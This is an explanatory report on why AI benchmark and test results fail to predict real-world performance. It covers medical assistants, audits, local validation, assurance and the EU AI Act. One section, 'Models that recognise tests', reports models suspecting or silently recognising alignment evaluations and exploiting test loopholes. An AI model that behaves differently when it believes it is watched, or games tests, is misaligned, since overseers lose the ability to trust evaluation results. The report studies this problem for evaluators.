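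Tools further widen the range of possible setups. ARC Prize also gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox where it could run its own code. For one maze game, the model wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, so a customer who turns off code execution should not expect the same performance.

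### A model alone and in people's hands

A deployer can control the settings but not what users type. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much users' input matters in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

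The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was about as good at choosing the level of care and better at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high, which would raise a rate of 33% to about 46%.

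The researchers read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants were hardly more selective, since 39% of the conditions in their final answers were relevant. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

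Neither of the usual inexpensive tests, exam questions and simulated patients, would have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, models scored above 80% on the questions while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. The team then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

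The gap between 95% and 34.5% may somewhat overstate the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and much better models now exist. Newer models would do better on the exam questions, but exam scores were a poor predictor of how well people did when they used the models.

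The study also tested only one way of using each model. The researchers connected GPT-4o to their own chat window, so participants did not use ChatGPT, which has its own instructions and features. When technical faults stopped the models from responding, they replaced the 98 affected participants. That is sensible in an experiment about medical advice, but anyone evaluating a deployed service would have to count such faults as failures.

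*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that evaluators should routinely measure how far a system changes what its users can achieve, rather than how good its output looks. By that standard, the three models made no measurable difference to people's choice of care and left them worse at identifying conditions than their usual methods would have. The paper collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems scored well on tests but did not prove useful, including the Epic sepsis model at Michigan. These cases show that the problem occurs in several fields, but not how often it occurs.

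### Models that recognise tests

The written situations used to test a language model may contain clues that they were invented, whereas a sepsis model receives the same kind of patient record in a study as on a ward. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

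Test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if it considers during tests that it might be being tested, because it may then behave differently. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and sees no misconduct. The 95% upper limit on the rate of misconduct is then about 0.3%. But if the model considered this possibility in 960 of the runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't, and 40 clean runs give an upper limit of about 7%. If customers' tasks seldom prompt such thoughts, the limit for ordinary use is much closer to 7% than to 0.3%. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit only slowly, because just one run in 25 would add to the 40.

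The 96% does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because of its suspicions. Considering a possibility is weaker than being convinced of it, and a model that has the same thought just as often in ordinary use might behave the same way there. An evaluator could compare runs with and without such reasoning, but the two sets may differ in other ways. For instance, scenarios that raise no suspicion might offer less opportunity for misconduct.

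A model that shows no suspicion may still have recognised that it was being tested. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised tests without writing it down, and OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the earlier model.

The trend was visible before these models came out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

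### Why general models might be easier to validate

General models also have the advantage of being easier to test than the narrow products that hospitals buy. Anyone with an account can test one, and many organisations do, so evidence about a popular model can come from banks, schools and clinics within weeks of its release. By contrast, more than half of the radiology products that Walston and colleagues found had only a single published study.

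Realistic tests are also becoming easier to produce. For *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), Choong, Greene and colleagues asked specialists in financial services how their organisations use AI, for example to draft credit memos or report suspicious transactions. A language model expanded six of these uses into 107 detailed scenarios, and people reviewed its work at each of three stages. Choong and colleagues suspect that unrealistic scenarios are one reason AI systems often do worse in practice than in the laboratory. Their scenarios are meant for future tests, so they do not yet show that greater realism narrows this gap.

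Trials with real users can be fast too. Bean and colleagues collected 2,400 responses in under eight weeks because they needed only volunteers with a computer. The Swedish mammography trial had to wait for cancers to appear, and its main result came out more than three years after its last screening examinations.

Broad training might also leave fewer situations that are new to a model. In the image experiments, the gains from training on more varied data ranged from large to none. ARC-AGI-3 gives stronger evidence because its designers built the games to be unfamiliar. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

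These are good reasons to expect more evidence about general models, and sooner, but that evidence also has to cover a far larger range of conditions. A radiology tool receives scans, while a bank's customers can type anything. Bengio and colleagues also describe the abilities of leading models as "jagged". In early 2026 such models answered expert-level science questions but could fail to count the objects in a picture or recover from a basic error in a long task. Newer models may have overcome those weaknesses. But as long as performance is this uneven, a deployer cannot assume that a model that passes a hard test will pass an easier one, as engineers would when extending a result from dense fog to light fog.

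Combining results from many organisations also requires knowing what each of them tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 recommendations for trials that measure how access to AI affects people's performance. It advises researchers to keep the model version fixed during a trial, to watch for control-group participants who use AI on their own, and to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, not about AI in general. With a closed model, other researchers may have only the logs, prompts and settings to work from, so results that omit them are hard to combine with others.

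The ease of testing is most useful to a deployer that tests its own finished product. The bank could run 100 scenarios through its complaints assistant every time the developer updates the model, whereas labelling brain scans from a new hospital can take an expert hundreds of hours. Someone at the bank would still have to read the answers and decide which were acceptable, and some scenarios would need real customers to type the questions.

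## What rules and practitioners ask of buyers and vendors

A bank that tests its own AI assistant has to decide which scenarios to run, what counts as a pass and what to ask of the developer. Researchers and regulators have begun to write rules for these decisions, but there is little evidence about how well the rules work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of responsible AI tools, about two thirds of which came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

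### What practitioners want from an audit

Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from them. They use "audit" to mean an assessment of whether test results, logs and documentation together support a stated claim. The requirements include stating what the audit leaves out, checking whether the test data cover the relevant people and operating conditions, and reassessing the system after important changes.

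In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement on a scale from 1 to 5. About 81% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and agreement with individual requirements ranged from 72% to 88%. The respondents also wrote 586 usable comments, two of which led to a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains. Under this requirement, auditors should identify the models, data, software and services that other organisations supply, assess how a failure or change in any of them could affect the system, and state how lack of access to these components limits their conclusion.

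The original list therefore left out the situation most buyers of AI products are in. But when Owotogbe and colleagues went back to the 74 papers, they found support for the new requirement in six.

A survey of opinion can show whether practitioners consider a requirement relevant, find its wording clear and think anything is missing, but not whether an audit that meets the requirement finds more faults. Respondents could also endorse all 43 requirements, whereas an auditor with two weeks and a fixed budget has to choose between them. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may rate a requirement highly because robustness sounds desirable, and that rating 43 items may have tired them.

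The sample is another reason for caution. Only 8% of the 1,720 people invited replied. Of the respondents whose answers counted, 57% were aged 18 to 24 and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. The team added the 44th requirement after the survey, so nobody rated it. Two comments and six papers are enough to put a subject on a checklist, but they are weak evidence of how much time an auditor should spend on it.

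The comments are more informative than the ratings, and 394 of the 586 led to changes in wording or scope. One respondent warned against overburdening low-risk systems, and another against reassessing a system after every minor change. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest testing whether the list improves audits by having several auditors examine the same system, some with the list and some without, and comparing the evidence they request and the conclusions they reach.

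### Testing again at every site

Narrow published studies would matter less if every deployer ran its own tests of the product. Alexey Youssef and colleagues propose making this the rule for medical AI in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023). They argue that passing a test on one or a few outside datasets cannot guarantee reliability elsewhere, especially when a model's inputs reflect how a hospital organises care. They would ask how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, when patients, care and record-keeping differ so much.

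Youssef and colleagues propose that a hospital first test the model on its own past records. The hospital then runs the model silently, compares the output with what happened to the patients, and uses the new data to adjust the model. It repeats the validation at intervals because patients and medical practice change. A hospital without suitable past records can start with the silent run. Youssef and colleagues see the local tuning of Epic's sepsis model as a step in this direction.

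To test the adjusted model, the hospital needs cases that it didn't use for the adjustment. Youssef and colleagues also want local validation to measure cost, disruption to work and fairness, but a silent run can't show how staff respond to output they never see. Accuracy becomes harder to measure once the model is in use, because if an alarm leads to treatment that prevents a patient from deteriorating, a simple count will include that alarm among the false ones.

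The main objection is that small deployers lack the data and the staff. Suppose a hospital sees 2,000 relevant patients a year, of whom 40 have the condition a tool is meant to detect. The tool flags 32 of the 40 and raises false alarms for 196 of the other 1,960. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 90%. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 250 cases, or more than six years. The interval for the false alarm rate is much narrower, from about 9% to 11%. After a year, the hospital would know whether the tool produces too many alarms for its staff, but not whether it misses a tenth of cases or a third.

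Several small hospitals could pool their cases, but a pooled figure might hide a problem at one of them. Staff time is harder to share because someone at each hospital has to determine which patients had the condition. Kim and colleagues note that many organisations lack the capacity or resources to design their own assurance process. The 2023 proposal is an opinion piece and gives no data on whether hospitals that validate repeatedly get better results.

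### Keeping to stated boundaries

A buyer that can't test a product widely can restrict its use. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit boundaries covering tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence that connects the tests to those boundaries. They propose that an organisation set out this evidence in a "Validity Case" for every claim on which it bases an important decision about people.

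The proposal gives the example of an employer whose model predicts whether someone will stay in a job for a year. The model predicts well for people the employer hired in the past. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low-scoring applicants automatically. This combines a forecast, a judgement of character and a claim that rejecting these applicants improves recruitment. The evidence supports only the forecast, and only for people like those already hired. Under the proposal, an assessor would require the employer to withdraw the judgement of character. The employer could not reject applicants automatically until it had evidence about the full range of applicants and the effects of the policy.

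Mukundan and colleagues add that a limit recorded only in technical documentation may have little effect on how people use a system, so it should also appear in the interface and in staff procedures. The Validity Case would list the changes that require new validation, such as a new model or patient population, and name someone with the power to suspend use.

Mukundan and colleagues recognise that boundaries are hard to draw for a system that accepts any text. What a user types next depends on the user, the interface and the model's last answer, so past conversations do not establish what future ones will contain. An average benchmark score does not guarantee performance in the intended use unless there is good reason to think that the test conversations resemble future ones. Mukundan and colleagues suggest confining the system to a limited workflow where possible, and elsewhere testing it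 on scenarios and making narrower claims.

Limiting an AI system to the workflow it was tested on requires a way to enforce the limit. Suppose a bank has tested its assistant only on card disputes, but 20% of customers' messages are about something else. The bank adds a filter that sends those messages to a person. If the filter misses one in 20 of them, the assistant will still answer 1% of all messages without having been tested on their subjects, or 100 a day if the bank receives 10,000. The bank also has to test the filter, and repeat the test when customers start asking about something new.

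### Bringing in an outside assessor

Buyers can also rely on someone else's assessment. Kim and colleagues designed an assurance process in which people outside the team that designs, builds and deploys a system review how the organisation built and manages it, as well as how it performs. The assessor interviews people ranging from the organisation's leaders to those the system affects, collects data, code and documentation, and grades each stage of the work on four levels. The lowest overall grade is for systems that the assessor did not have enough access to evaluate, so a supplier's refusal to share information would appear in the result.

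The team tried the process on a tool for tagging business documents at a large company and one for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would not have detected. Managers had pushed for the document tool with little evidence that it was feasible, and its developers had not adequately consulted the intended users. At the housing agency, a user had no way to find out how the model affected the people it was meant to help.

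Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation in either trial, so the part of the process that grades results remains untested. They note that outsiders often struggle to obtain such material unless the law requires its release. They also interviewed six experts found through professional contacts. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better.

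*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), published by the Alan Turing Institute, gives the buyer a larger role. Its proposal draws on interviews with 28 people and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. The supplier and the government customer would together fill in a "system card" covering the model, the rest of the system and its supply chain. Guidance would set out what counts as good evidence, trained government staff would review the card, and contract clauses would oblige the supplier to disclose what the reviewers need. Powell and Oswald found that existing model cards, the short documents that often accompany AI models, tend not to separate claims from evidence, which suits suppliers who want to promote a product.

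This arrangement addresses both main objections to outside assurance, because the customer's staff know where they will use the system and the contract gives them access. But they are not independent of the organisation that wants to use the system. The customer also needs bargaining power to obtain these contract clauses, which an intelligence agency may have but a village clinic does not. Powell and Oswald report further concerns from their interviews, including trade secrecy, costs that start-ups cannot afford and the risk that assurance becomes a rubber stamp and creates false confidence.

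The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as vital to building confidence in AI, but the assurance market is immature. A lack of skills, funding, information and clear regulatory guidance limits supply, and buyers are confused about what is on offer, according to the trade association techUK's summary of *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026).

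### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these practices. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medical devices. The provider of such a system, usually its developer, must show that it meets these requirements before selling it. Tamponi and colleagues explain that Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults. A system that keeps learning after sale also needs safeguards against feedback loops that could bias its output. Providers that break their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

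Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, so what counts as appropriate depends largely on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The instructions must state the level of accuracy and robustness the provider tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. These instructions may be the most useful thing the Act gives buyers, because they should contain much of what public documents now leave out.

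The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious incidents. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The Act places no general duty on deployers to measure a system's accuracy on their own cases before using it, so it requires less than Youssef and colleagues propose.

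A deployer that changes an AI system's purpose can take on the provider's duties. If a company buys a general writing assistant and sets it up to screen job applications, which is a high-risk use, Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. The company must then show that the system complies. The original provider has to cooperate and supply information, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Article 25 also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk.

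The Act's timetable is less settled than its duties. The Act adopted in 2024 set deadlines of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A buyer should check the current official text before assuming a vendor already has to comply. The buyer should also ask when the product went on sale, because most systems sold before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly.

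### The case for standards by sector

The Act leaves the technical detail to standards. Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards cannot supply enough detail, because the right test depends on the use, the data and the type of model. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it also blocks harmless videos. A shop may accept false alarms to miss fewer thieves. Resistance to attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

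When Tamponi and colleagues wrote in 2025, Europe had adopted just one international document on robustness, the technical report on neural networks, which gives only an overview of methods. They expected a planned addition to include tests and metrics, but only for neural networks. They warn that providers will have to interpret the law themselves and may make arbitrary choices. They propose general standards for principles and vocabulary, and standards for each sector that identify its main risks and guide the choice of tests. To keep the standards from becoming obsolete, they also propose a regularly updated collection of tests and benchmarks, to which providers could propose additions.

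A standard for chest X-ray software could, for instance, require results for each major scanner manufacturer, so that each hospital wouldn't have to ask for them. But it could not establish that a product works on a particular ward. And if vendors propose tests, someone has to check that they don't favour tests their own products pass. Owotogbe and colleagues also want flexibility, but they would standardise the evidence that a claim requires and let the choice of tests and thresholds depend on the context.

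### Compliance records and performance

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against comparing products using records kept to comply with rules. Their example is driverless cars. California has required companies that test such cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. The state agency that collects the reports says they are not meant for comparing companies. The companies choose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if their cars drive equally well.

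National crash reports have other weaknesses. Early details may be unverified, and several reports may describe the same crash. The figures also do not account for how far each company's cars have driven, so a company with more reports may simply have more cars in use. Even crash rates per mile would mislead if one company drives mostly on quiet suburban roads and another in a city centre.

Lin and colleagues consider studies stronger evidence if they adjust for distance driven. One such study compared crashes by Waymo's driverless cars over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. It needed mileage data that only Waymo held, so the best-informed evaluator also had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues recommend that anyone making such a comparison first specify the ability in question, the outcome measured, the opportunities for failure, the conditions of use, how the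 data were collected and the basis for comparison.

A hospital can take a CE mark as a sign that a product has met the legal requirements for its intended purpose, but the mark doesn't measure how many cases the product will miss at that hospital.

### What a buyer needs to know to use one result

The requirements of Owotogbe, Mukundan, Powell and their co-authors can be applied to a single published result. Take the invented collapsed-lung tool again, and suppose that version 2.3 flagged 90 of 100 collapsed lungs in the city hospital's emergency department, with a specificity of 90%. A smaller hospital wants to use the tool at night to move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue. It would need to find out the following:

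1. Which version is on sale, and at what alert threshold? If the vendor now sells version 2.5, the hospital can ask it to run both versions on the same images and report how often they disagree. Two versions with the same score can make different mistakes.

2. How did the researchers decide which lungs had collapsed? If they relied on radiologists' readings of the same X-rays, small collapses visible only on a CT scan would not have counted as missed.

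3. Which patients did the study cover? The smaller hospital also X-rays children and people in intensive care. Unless the vendor has results for these groups, the hospital should keep them out of the automated queue. It should also ask how many of the study's patients already had a chest tube.

4. What equipment produced the images? The hospital needs the scanner manufacturers and the image-processing settings, and results for each manufacturer if it uses a different one.

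5. Which images did the researchers exclude? If they left out blurred X-rays, the hospital should ask what the tool does with them. A tool that gives a blurred image a low score would send it to the back of the queue.

6. How precise is the result? With 90 of 100 cases found, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. The hospital should plan for the lower figure.

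7. How many alarms will staff receive? If the hospital takes 50 X-rays a night and 2% show a collapsed lung, the published figures imply nearly six alarms a night, about five of them false.

8. What did people do with the output? In the study, a radiologist had already looked at each image. At the smaller hospital nobody looks until the tool has sorted the queue, so a patient whose collapsed lung the tool misses may wait longer than before. The hospital needs evidence about waiting times as well as accuracy.

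9. What does the tool depend on? If it sends images to a cloud service or uses another company's model, the contract should require notice before either changes.

10. What result would stop the purchase? At one collapsed lung a night, three months of silent running would provide about 90 cases, enough to estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within about six points. The hospital should set the lowest acceptable figure before the run starts, and decide who can switch the tool off later.
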